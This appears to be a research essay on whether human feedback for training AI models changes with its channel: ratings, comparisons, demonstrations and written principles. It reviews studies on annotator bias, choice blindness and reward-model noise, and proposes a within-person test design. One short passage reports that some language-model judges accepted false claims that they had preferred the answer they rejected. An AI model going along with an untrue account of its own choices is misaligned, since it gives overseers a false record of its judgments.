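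A rating requires less composing, but the Pew results suggest that people soften their scores when somebody is listening. A comparison leaves less room for tact, because the rater has to pick one answer over the other unless the form allows a tie. But it doesn't protect against the wish to teach. Accepting or rejecting a split is also a choice between two options, and people changed those choices once they knew that an AI would learn from them. Answering quickly may not help either, if the change is as intuitive as the 2025 experiments suggest.

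The conditions under which people give judgments may matter more than the mode they use. Doctors who write cautious demonstrations under their own names might be just as cautious in signed comparisons.

No study appears to have measured social desirability bias across all four channels, so this ordering is a prediction. A researcher could test it by having the same annotators work in every channel, while randomly varying whether a supervisor sees their names and, separately, whether they believe their answers will train a model. Training an AI can have a lasting effect on how people answer, so each annotator should hold only one of the two beliefs throughout. If answers changed when a supervisor could see the names, that would suggest annotators wanted to look good or please their employer. If answers changed only with the belief about training, the researcher would still have to decide whether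 those answers are distorted or are better evidence of how people want the model to behave.

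## Demonstrations: what people show and what they prefer

Suppose the nurse writes a reply to the patient taking ibuprofen, and a month later someone shows it to her beside a model's answer. She doesn't recognise her reply, and she picks the model's. She could do this without having changed her mind. She may have lacked the skill to write the answer she prefers, or she may have had the skill but written out of habit, the way she writes to every patient. Or she may have meant her reply as a lesson for the model, and stressed things she would not stress to a patient. More time or a good editor would help if she lacked the skill, but would do little if she was writing out of habit or to teach the model.

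### Recognising what one cannot write

A simple argument supports Lambert's intuition that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Anyone who can judge answers can also produce a good one, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that the difference between the two abilities is therefore the effort this search takes. The nurse could write forty drafts and keep the best, but in practice she writes one.

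Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured the gap between what people write and what they prefer in the same participants. They asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political proposals each. Participants expressed each opinion as a number from 0 to 100, then as bullet points, then as a paragraph of at least 100 words. A language model wrote another paragraph from one of these three, and participants could edit it until it reflected their view. They then chose which paragraph they would use to explain their opinion to someone. They chose the AI's version in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. In just over half of the cases where they chose the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

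Participants knew which paragraph was theirs, so modesty or pride may have affected the choice. The AI's paragraphs also may not simply have been what people would have written with more skill. Readers who didn't know where the paragraphs came from rated the same writers as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more politically extreme (by 4.5) when they read the AI versions. Most writers had said that they didn't want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up with new writers, the researchers generated several AI drafts and selected the one they predicted would stay closest to the writer's apparent stance. This halved the exaggeration, but people chose the AI's version less often (48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%). The selected drafts also seemed less clear and less confident, which may be why people liked them less. When people compare paragraphs, they can therefore choose the better-written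 one even if their own clumsier demonstration is closer to what they think.

An older result shows why developers care about the skill gap. WebGPT was a 2021 system that answered questions by searching the web. It first learned to imitate human demonstrators. It then generated 64 answers to each question and submitted the one scored highest by a reward model trained on comparisons. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting a tie as half. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argue in *WebGPT* that imitation alone should not be expected to pass 50%, although it might do so by avoiding the demonstrators' occasional mistakes. The result is for the contractors as a group, so it doesn't show that any of them preferred the model's answer to their own.

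People are not always better at judging than at producing. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had 195 Americans each solve three school maths problems and grade nine solutions to other problems. Participants solved 80.8% of the problems correctly. They correctly graded 83.1% of the flawless solutions, 80.3% of those with a wrong answer, and 74.5% of those with a right answer but faulty reasoning. Grading took less time than solving, but it wasn't clearly more accurate. If anything, these figures overstate how well people grade relative to how well they solve, because a guessed grade is far more likely to be right than a guessed solution.

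The graders did worst, close to chance, when a solution lacked an essential step. Similarly, a nurse who would include the warning about black stools in her own reply might not notice that it is missing from answer B. Her demonstration would then be a better guide to her medical judgment than her rating.

### Habit: driving and being driven

People can also demonstrate what they usually do rather than what they prefer. Research on self-driving cars has tested this, since engineers have often assumed that a car should copy its owner's driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recruited 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, the same students rode as passengers through parts of the route in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell them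 that one of the styles was theirs, and disguised it by changing the scenery and the order of the manoeuvres and by smoothing out wobbles caused by the simulator's steering.

After each of four driving tasks, the students rated every style for everyday use and for similarity to their own driving. The researchers also computed a defensiveness score from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through a turn. The score let them compare each student's actual style, the style the student preferred and the style the student believed to be their own on one scale.

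Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The style they preferred correlated strongly with the style they believed was theirs (r = 0.86), but the style they believed was theirs correlated much more weakly with their actual style (r = 0.40). Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of them failed to identify their own driving. They apparently wanted a car that drove the way they thought they drove. If asked how the car should drive, they might well have said "like me", and copying their recorded driving would then have given them the wrong style.

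The evidence for a general preference for caution is weaker than the p-value suggests. The test treated about 60 choices from 15 people as independent. The gap was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the others the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Basu and colleagues also report that nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. This is weak evidence on its own, because nearly everyone choosing at random among four styles would do the same. The strong correlation between the style students preferred and the style they believed was their own may arise partly because they gave both ratings in the same interview, so that a style they liked also seemed familiar.

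The simulator didn't move, which may have made it harder to sense speed. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a moving simulator. Ten of their 42 participants stopped because of motion sickness. The other 32 rode along rural roads in four styles, one of which mimicked their own driving. They tended to favour a more passive style, and the researchers could not confirm that people prefer to be driven the way they drive. The wider literature is divided, and *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites two studies on each side. It recommends collecting feedback while people use the automated system instead of recording their own driving.

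Even a reliable gap might not be an inconsistency. People can reasonably want more distance from the car ahead when someone else is driving, because a passenger doesn't know when the driver is about to brake and can't brake herself. Similarly, the nurse may write a short reply because she expects to see the patient tomorrow, but want a longer one from a model that will never follow up.

Basu and colleagues told the students to drive as they would on real roads, whereas developers usually ask annotators to write the reply they would want from the model. Annotators might therefore depart from their habits more than the students did, if they are aware of those habits. The low correlation between the students' believed and actual driving styles suggests that many people are unaware of their habits.

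### Showing and doing

Sometimes a demonstrator departs from her usual behaviour on purpose. A cook who is teaching a beginner may wash her hands slowly and in full view after touching raw chicken, though she would do it quickly if she were alone. In *Showing versus Doing*, which they first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) turn this into a mathematical model. It starts with an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, and who uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each goal is. The teacher anticipates these inferences. With goal g, she picks course of action j with probability

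P(show j | g) = P(g | j)^α / Σ P(g | j′)^α

where P(g | j) is the observer's belief in goal g after seeing j, and the sum runs over every course j′ she could take. The power α sets how selective she is. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she almost always picks the most telling course.

A small example uses a grid three squares wide and two high. The demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row. Goal X is in the top left corner and goal Y is in the top right. The demonstrator can reach each goal by two routes, both two steps long. The probabilities for doing the task are invented for illustration and allow for occasional mistakes. The observer considers X and Y equally likely beforehand.

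| Route | Doing, goal X | Doing, goal Y | Observer's belief in X | Showing X, α = 1 | Showing X, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up to X | 45% | 2% | 95.7% | 48% | 77% |
| Up, then left to X | 45% | 8% | 84.9% | 42% | 23% |
| Up, then right to Y | 8% | 45% | 15.1% | 8% | 0% |
| Right, then up to Y | 2% | 45% | 4.3% | 2% | 0% |

Someone who only wants to reach X has no reason to favour either route. But someone heading for Y would rarely start by going left, so after seeing the route that starts left, the observer's belief in X is 45 / (45 + 2), or 95.7%. A selective teacher therefore goes left first about three times as often as she goes up first.

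Ho and colleagues tested the model with online workers. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the model predicted that people who were showing would choose a route that made their goal clearer. They did so on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people who were showing swerved more often, perhaps to make it look as if they were heading straight for it.

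The second experiment had 58 participants and a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly to step on. People who were showing the task knew that someone else would watch them and then cross a different grid. They visited a greater variety of safe colours and returned to squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only doing the task. Some looped back and forth between safe tiles, which did not help them get across. A standard algorithm for inferring goals from behaviour learned the tile values better from these routes than from the efficient ones, even though it did not account for teaching.

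Demonstrating in order to teach can therefore make the data more informative, provided that the learner infers the goal behind the behaviour. But a language model trained to imitate demonstrations learns the behaviour itself. If the nurse mentions black stools three times to make sure the model learns to include them, it may learn to repeat its warnings. She would probably not prefer a repetitive reply in a comparison, although the ultimatum-game experiments suggest that the wish to teach can change simple choices too.

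### Mistaking one for the other

A learner inferring what a demonstrator values has to assume either that she is teaching or that she isn't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the two possible mistakes with a robot that must infer whether it may walk on the grass, given that the pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed, a person going about her business is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching will always walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

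Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees someone walk on the pavement. If it assumes that she is going about her business, the chance that grass is allowed falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. If it assumes that she is teaching, the chance falls to zero. A robot that mistakes a deliberate lesson for ordinary behavior therefore infers too little. If it mistakes ordinary behavior for a lesson, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden when the person may just have happened to take the pavement. A developer would make the second mistake by concluding from the nurse's short reply that she objects to dietary advice, when she merely didn't think of it.

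Milli and Dragan prove that reading doing as showing is the worse mistake, or at least never the better one. Write U(person, learner) for how well the two do together. Then

U(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaching, expects doing) ≥ U(doing, expects doing) ≥ U(doing, expects teaching)

The outer two inequalities hold because each learner responds as well as possible to the kind of person it is designed for. The middle one holds because a teacher chooses demonstrations that help a learner designed for ordinary behaviour at least as much as ordinary behaviour would. The proof assumes that the person and the learner have the same goal and that teaching does not make the outcome worse.

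They then reanalysed the data from the coloured-tile experiment. Even with people who had been asked to show, the learner that expected ordinary behaviour inferred the tile values slightly more accurately than the learner that expected teaching, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that people followed the instruction unevenly, and the teaching model described only 70.0% of them better than the model of ordinary behaviour did. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell to 90%. This was still too high to explain its poor results with real people, so people must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too. Developers who don't know what annotators had in mind are safer assuming that the annotators were just doing the task.

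### What a perfect demonstration leaves open

Suppose no habit or lesson gets in the nurse's way, and she writes exactly the reply she would choose over all others. Her comparisons could still answer questions that her demonstration leaves open.

Suppose a demonstrator values a reply at w₁ × safety + w₂ × warmth. Her own reply scores 3 on both. Answer A scores 3 for safety and 1 for warmth, and answer B scores 1 and 3. Her demonstration implies that her reply is at least as good as A, so w₂ ≥ 0, and at least as good as B, so w₁ ≥ 0. It doesn't show whether she prefers A or B. If she also picks A over B, then w₁ ≥ w₂, which halves the range of possible weights. This matters when the model can't write a reply as good as hers and has to produce something like A or B instead.

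*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for an agent that moves through an environment. A demonstration shows that one course of action was at least as good as the alternatives from the same starting point. Comparisons can rank any two courses, including two poor ones or two with different starting points. With unlimited feedback, any set of reward weights that fits all the comparisons also fits all the demonstrations, but some weights that fit all the demonstrations contradict a comparison.

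The proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake, that value is a weighted sum of known features, and that the teacher can request any comparison. It also assumes that the demonstrations leave the order of at least one pair unsettled, which rules out environments where demonstrations and comparisons would be equally informative. Annotators usually compare two answers to the same message, so their choices don't rank a reply to one patient against a reply to another. Those choices can still order A and B, which is enough to give comparisons an advantage.

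Demonstrations did better when feedback was scarce. In simulations of one small grid, Larian and colleagues drew between one and 20 random pieces of feedback of each kind. Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible weights at every number of pieces, and comparisons came close only from about 15 onwards. A single demonstration is informative because it implies that each chosen step was at least as good as every alternative at that point. But counting pieces of feedback favours demonstrations, since writing a reply takes much longer than choosing between two.

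The advantage also depends on the demonstrator making no mistakes. If the nurse's reply was only the best she could manage, a learner that treats it as better than every possible reply will draw many false conclusions, whereas a mistaken comparison would mislead it about only one pair of replies.

The choice of situations can also create a gap. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave undetermined some weights that matter in another. A developer who collects demonstrations on one set of medical questions and comparisons on a different set might infer different values from the same consistent nurse. If a model trained on her demonstrations ranks B higher and she then picks A, she hasn't contradicted herself, because she never ranked the two in her demonstrations. To find a real conflict, the developer would have to see her choose another answer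 over the one she wrote.

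## Language: what people say and what they choose

In language feedback, the nurse can state the rule that the developer would have to guess from a demonstration. If she writes "always name the signs that need a hospital", the developer can apply it to thousands of answers she will never see. She can add an exception ("unless the patient is already in one") or a reason ("black stools can mean internal bleeding"). If she only chooses answer A over answer B, the developer doesn't learn the rule, the exception or the reason. A names the signs, but it is also shorter and plainer than B, so the developer can't tell which difference mattered to her.

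### Telling and showing

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a rule people learn from language and from demonstration in *Show or tell?*. They paired online participants as teacher and learner in a game. The learner steered a figure around a screen to collect shapes worth plus or minus one point, but only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, some teachers typed a message, while others replayed the level as the learner watched. Some rules were simple, such as "pink is good", and others combined features, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". At the end, learners gave the value of all eight kinds of object.

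Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners who received messages knew more than those who watched demonstrations, especially when the rule was complicated. The paper's regression implies that messages, compared with demonstrations, multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rule, 2.3 for the middle one and 3.6 for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one.

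In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. Their messages worked much worse, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. Most demonstrators just collected as many points as possible, which they could do without knowing what the good objects had in common. Words therefore convey a rule well when the speaker can name the features that matter. The nurse can name black stools, but she may not be able to say what makes an answer sound kind, and a demonstration may work better for that.

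Different people taught in each condition, and the researchers assigned the values, so the teachers were not reporting their own preferences. The experiments measure the information each channel loses between teacher and learner. That loss alone could lead a developer to two different conclusions about what the same nurse thinks, even if her opinion never changed.

### What the words leave out

People who explain a rule in words often leave part of it out. In an earlier game of this kind, described in *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers who typed messages pointed out the most valuable objects immediately but said later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Instructions to an AI are probably incomplete in the same way. The PRISM study asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats their short answers as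 "top of mind" preferences rather than complete ones. Someone who mentions only honesty and politeness may also want medical warnings.

Principles also usually come without weights. "Be brief" and "warn about danger" are both easy to accept until an answer can't do both. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge which of two answers each principle favoured, and found that principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Annotators' choices in those pairs show which principles they put first. In two public datasets, they most clearly favoured answers that rejected conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, or cruelty. This ordering depends on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles.

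People may also value a principle differently when they see it alone. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared two constitutions (sets of principles for a model to follow). Factuality was important when people chose between whole constitutions, but it ranked tenth when they scored 20 principles one by one. This resembles the difference between joint and separate judgment, although choosing a constitution and scoring a principle are also different questions.

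The phrasing of a principle affects how well it seems to match people's choices. According to *C3AI* (2025), principles with positive wording ("most reliable") were 27% more likely to match human preferences than principles with negative wording ("least unreliable"). Because the two phrases mean much the same thing, an annotator who wrote the negative version could look less consistent than a colleague with identical views.

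### Testing words against later verdicts

Developers can fill some of these gaps by asking questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 participants up to five minutes to convey their preferences about one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph, some judged examples, and some answered questions from GPT-4. Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgments from what they had provided.

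GPT-4's questions led to better final predictions than people's own paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. For articles, its questions, particularly the open-ended ones, also worked significantly better than asking people to judge articles from an existing collection. What people say in a few minutes can therefore predict their later judgments better than a few minutes of judging examples. Each prediction was about the person who had supplied the words, but the methods were compared between groups of only 20 to 30 people.

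For email addresses, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. This may have been chance, but some participants did contradict themselves. One wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in .edu. The researchers suggest that people may not fully understand their own preferences in technical subjects. A simpler possibility is that this person didn't think of .edu when writing the rule.

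The result also depends on how a system interprets the answers. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), open-ended questions far outperformed pairwise ones when a language model made the predictions. But replacing the language model with a statistical method that can learn from pairwise choices, but not from open-ended answers, improved the results even more. A type of answer can therefore seem uninformative because the system interprets it poorly.

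### Do people know their own reasons?

The nurse's reason for choosing A could be clear and complete but still wrong about what influenced her. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and that, when asked why they did something, they rely on general theories about what would plausibly cause such a response. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recounts their best-known example, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and the reasons they gave were based on differences that didn't exist.

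People can also be unaware that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people wrote an essay against their own opinion and then moved towards the essay's position. When the experimenters asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, while a control group remembered their earlier opinions correctly. A researcher who finds a conflict between two channels therefore can't rule out a change of opinion just by asking the annotator whether she changed her mind.

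Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real influence is noticeable and is also a plausible cause. A missing warning about bleeding meets both conditions, so the nurse is probably right when she gives it as her reason. The order of the answers on the screen does not seem a plausible cause of a medical judgment, so she is unlikely to mention it even if it affected her.

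Critics thought the case against verbal reports went too far. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the evidence selective and argued that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to, especially if they think aloud during the task. On their account, people who are asked later why they did something may need information they never attended to, so they have to infer an answer. Tests of reports made after a task have found substantial forgetting and invention.

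Annotation forms usually ask people to explain a choice after they make it, which is less reliable than recording what they say while deciding. If a nurse is comparing two answers, for example, her remarks as she reads would be better evidence of what she noticed than a sentence she types afterwards. Even those remarks might leave out an influence she wasn't aware of.

### Giving a reason can change the choice

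Asking people for reasons can also change the preference they are trying to explain. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students evaluate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. Their judgments weren't necessarily worse, since people can reasonably disagree with experts about jam.

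In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) judged participants' choices by how satisfied they later were with them. They showed 43 students two art posters (a Monet and a Van Gogh) and three humorous ones. A random half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies. Each student then took one poster home. Of the 21 students who hadn't given reasons, 20 chose an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When the researchers telephoned about three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

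Wilson and colleagues think this happens because some qualities are easier to put into words than others. Someone may love a Monet without being able to say why, but can easily say that a haystack is a dull subject. The reasons that are easy to state then count for more than usual, until the person goes back to judging as they normally do. The sample was small, but if analysing reasons had simply helped the students discover what they wanted, it would be hard to explain why they regretted their choices.

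This predicts that annotators who must explain their choices will give more weight to things that are easy to name, such as a missing fact, and less to things like tone. The effect should be weaker for experts. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for a similar shift and found that GPT-4's questions did not noticeably change people's verdicts. But people in the comparison group had written a paragraph about their preferences. Because both groups had put their views into words, the study could not show whether doing so changes people's verdicts.

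### Choice blindness

Wu tested how closely annotators' reasons are tied to their choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, Wu showed workers a new page with only the answer they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, Wu secretly swapped in the rejected answer, labeled as the one they had selected.

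Workers objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers challenged none of their four swaps. One worker had picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The page then displayed an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% figure probably overstates how many people failed to notice the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written justification mentioned it, and a worker who suspected a glitch might have said nothing. When answers to a final questionnaire are included, 40% of workers showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task. Some of the justifications that didn't mention a swap fitted the answer the worker had originally chosen. The answers in each pair may also have been hard to choose between, since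 workers agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time.

In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the answers and the recorded choice doesn't change, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the choices were good. It does show that people can draw a fluent, specific reason from the text on the screen instead of from their earlier judgment. A developer who collects reasons on a separate page should at least keep both answers visible there.

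To estimate the harm from unstable labels, Wu trained reward models on the same dataset after reversing some of its labels at random. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for a small model, while a larger model required about 33%. Accuracy was much less sensitive to the reversed labels, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% were reversed, which a developer could easily miss.

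Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random. This is expected, because such labels contain no information about which answer people preferred.

Wrong labels appeared to do the most damage on close pairs. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed the small model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the labels on the clearest pairs were reversed. But annotators who can't tell two answers apart would get about half of the labels right by guessing, so reversing every one is a harsher test than real annotation. Wu also chose the share of wrong labels rather than estimating it from the workers. The 91% is a rate of unchallenged swaps and can't be read as an error rate for training data.

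Some AI judges also accept false claims about what they chose. When Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases. Four of the 15 accepted it significantly more often when their first reply had given a choice without reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

### Stated priorities and ratings

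*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM for the largest comparison of what people say they value in AI answers with how the same people rate them. The 1,396 participants first scored how much seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety, mattered to them, then rated 29,347 answers. If stated priorities guide ratings, people who score factuality high should reward factual answers more than other people do.

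Whether people gave higher ratings to models that were strong on the qualities they cared about depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. They first used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a sign of factual content. A person's priorities had almost no relation to how strongly these features affected their ratings (0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08). The researchers then used other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model was. On this measure, people did give higher ratings to models that matched their priorities (0.93 points).

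The first result is better explained by poor text measures than by people not knowing what they want. For example, the density of numbers and names in an answer was barely related to how factual people found it. The second measure has problems too, because it averages many people's opinions, and models that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the others. Even so, the link largely disappeared when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the wrong quality.

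Length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other text feature, though the survey had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher. People's written comments predicted how much length mattered to them, but their relative priorities didn't. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations.

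However, they may not have preferred short answers. Extending the fitted trend to someone who asked for brevity in every other conversation would reduce the 5.6-point advantage only to about zero. The extrapolation is rough, and the coding rules found only about a fifth of the requests for shorter or longer answers. Still, a developer who took "please be shorter" as a general preference for short answers could overcorrect.

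The reasons people gave for their choices closely matched their perceptions of the chosen answer but hardly matched its measurable features. People perceived longer answers as more factual. Someone might therefore sincerely write "I chose it because it was informative" when the answer's length had created part of that impression. Participants scored their reasons and perceptions at the same time and in similar words, which probably accounts for some of the match.

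Chen and colleagues found that people's words added little to predictions of how they would order new answers. A model that ignored individual differences ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities changed accuracy by −0.23 to +0.02 percentage points, and adding their written comments raised it by 0.13 points. Feature weights learned from a person's ratings in their other conversations didn't help either (−0.02 points). With about six conversations per person, even people's own ratings were too noisy to improve the predictions, so the weak predictions from words aren't evidence that people misreport their preferences.

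### Principles and rankings

OpenAI's collective alignment project comes closer to comparing people's principles with their verdicts on specific cases. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants scored six ready-made criteria, and any they wrote themselves, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In the CoVal dataset, Hitzig and colleagues combined the criteria for each prompt into a score for each answer:

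score = sum of (mean rating × n^¼) over the criteria the answer meets / highest achievable sum

Here n is the number of people who rated a criterion. A criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one rated equally highly by a single person.

On the original answers, these scores put 61% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking, compared with 50% by guessing. A shorter list of up to four compatible criteria per prompt matched the crowd's order on 58%. The agreement is modest, given that the same group supplied both the criteria and the rankings, and had just seen the answers when they scored the criteria.

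The corresponding figure for new answers was about 75%, but Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the sets of answers differed. For the new set, a language model rewrote the crowd's favourite answer twice, once to satisfy more of the criteria and once to improve it generally. If rewriting also made the answers better in other ways, people could have preferred them for reasons unrelated to the criteria.

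Neither publication reports how well each participant's criteria predicted that participant's ranking. The 61% figure comes from comparing one average with another, and the 80% agreement OpenAI reported was with the company's principles rather than people's own. OpenAI also did not check its final proposals for the Model Spec with the participants.

A within-person analysis of the original answers would still be biased towards agreement, because people scored the criteria after ranking and could favour those that justified their ranking. Having them score the criteria first would avoid this, but the poster experiment suggests doing so might change the ranking.

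## How to measure a mode effect in the same person

To find out whether the nurse and her colleagues judge answers differently when rating than when comparing, a developer needs each of them to judge the same answers in both channels. The developer also needs to know how often they would contradict themselves if the channel stayed the same. To get both, the developer can give each annotator 80 pairs of answers and have a computer split them at random into four sets of 20, separately for each person. Everyone judges all 80 pairs in one session and again two weeks later.

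| Set | First session | Second session | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rating | Comparison | Effect of switching channel |
| 2 | Comparison | Rating | The same switch in the other order |
| 3 | Rating | Rating | Retest reliability of ratings |
| 4 | Comparison | Comparison | Retest reliability of comparisons |

Having the same people judge the same pairs in both channels rules out mode selection. Survey researchers who have to compare different people often adjust for age, education and similar characteristics. Klausch, Schouten and Hox (2014) point out, in *The use of within-subject experiments for estimating measurement effects in mixed-mode surveys*, that these are usually only weakly related to people's answers or to their willingness to respond. A person's own earlier answer is a much better basis for comparison.

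If everyone rated first, any effect of practice or boredom would look like an effect of comparing. One channel can also influence the other. Once the nurse has seen the warning about black stools in answer A, she may mark answer B down for omitting it when she later rates B alone. If ratings and comparisons conflict more often in one set than in the other, the order probably matters. *Extending the within-persons experimental design*, a methods chapter, recommends randomising features such as question order so that researchers don't have to assume that the first answer has no effect on the second.

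Sets 3 and 4 show how much people disagree with themselves anyway. Researchers rarely collect this information. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report retest reliability. If people repeat about 70% of their choices, around 320 repeated judgments are enough to estimate that figure to within five percentage points. Sixteen annotators with 20 repeated pairs each would supply them, though a careful researcher would recruit more because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

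In set 4, the two answers should also swap sides in the second session. Otherwise an annotator who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study that reversed the order of two responses when annotators scored their similarity a second time. The study also included pairs of identical responses to check that annotators were reading.

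### Memory and learning

If the nurse remembers giving A a 3 and B a 4, she may pick B two weeks later to be consistent, even though she now sees what it leaves out, and that would hide a mode effect. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) tested how well people remember their answers by returning to an early question at the end of a web survey. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, 60% of people could reproduce their first answer, but many could have done so because they still held the same opinion. The researchers attributed 17% of the correct answers to memory, based on the difference between people who said they remembered their answer and people who said they didn't. A one-minute grammar task, intended to disrupt memory, made no difference.

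Memory within a channel biases the conclusion in the opposite direction. If the nurse repeats her old scores from memory in set 3, her ratings look more reliable than they are, and the channel seems to cause more of the conflict in sets 1 and 2 than it does. This may be the bigger risk, since repeating a 4 is easier than working out which choice would match two earlier scores.

A longer gap between sessions gives people more time to forget, but also more time to change. Klausch and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, and annotation researchers have not agreed on an interval. Work done between the sessions can also change people. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in 30 dialogues each. They then spent two weeks labelling about 175 other dialogues before labelling the first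 30 again from scratch.

On average, people kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique. Some of the changes were probably noise, but others followed a pattern. The total number of labels hardly changed, but annotators used "liking" 25% less often and "labeling", a more specific technique, 46% more often. They had apparently learned to tell similar techniques apart. If the second round had used a different channel, a researcher without repeats in the same channel might have attributed all of these changes to the switch.

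The four-set design accounts for learning because learning also affects sets 3 and 4. Klausch and colleagues recommend accounting for it with a separate control group that answers twice in the same mode, but in this design each annotator is her own control.

### Removing the noise

To correlate the two channels, the developer needs a number from each. For a rating, this can be the score for A minus the score for B, and for a comparison, a mark from 2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). Suppose these correlate at 0.50 in sets 1 and 2. This does not by itself show a large mode effect, because random errors lower the correlation even when people apply the same values in both channels. The errors add variation to each channel that the other does not share.

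Suppose the retest reliabilities from sets 3 and 4 are 0.60 for the rating gaps and 0.70 for the comparisons. The highest correlation to expect is then √(0.60 × 0.70), or about 0.65. Dividing by this ceiling removes the noise:

corrected correlation = 0.50 / √(0.60 × 0.70) ≈ 0.77

Noise therefore explains about half of the gap between 0.50 and a perfect 1. The rest suggests that people's stable judgments differ between the channels.

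A rating gap is usually less reliable than a single rating. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.80, and the ratings of the two answers in a pair correlate at 0.50, the reliability of the gap is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A developer who mistakenly used 0.80 in the correction would get 0.67 instead of 0.77 and overstate the mode effect.

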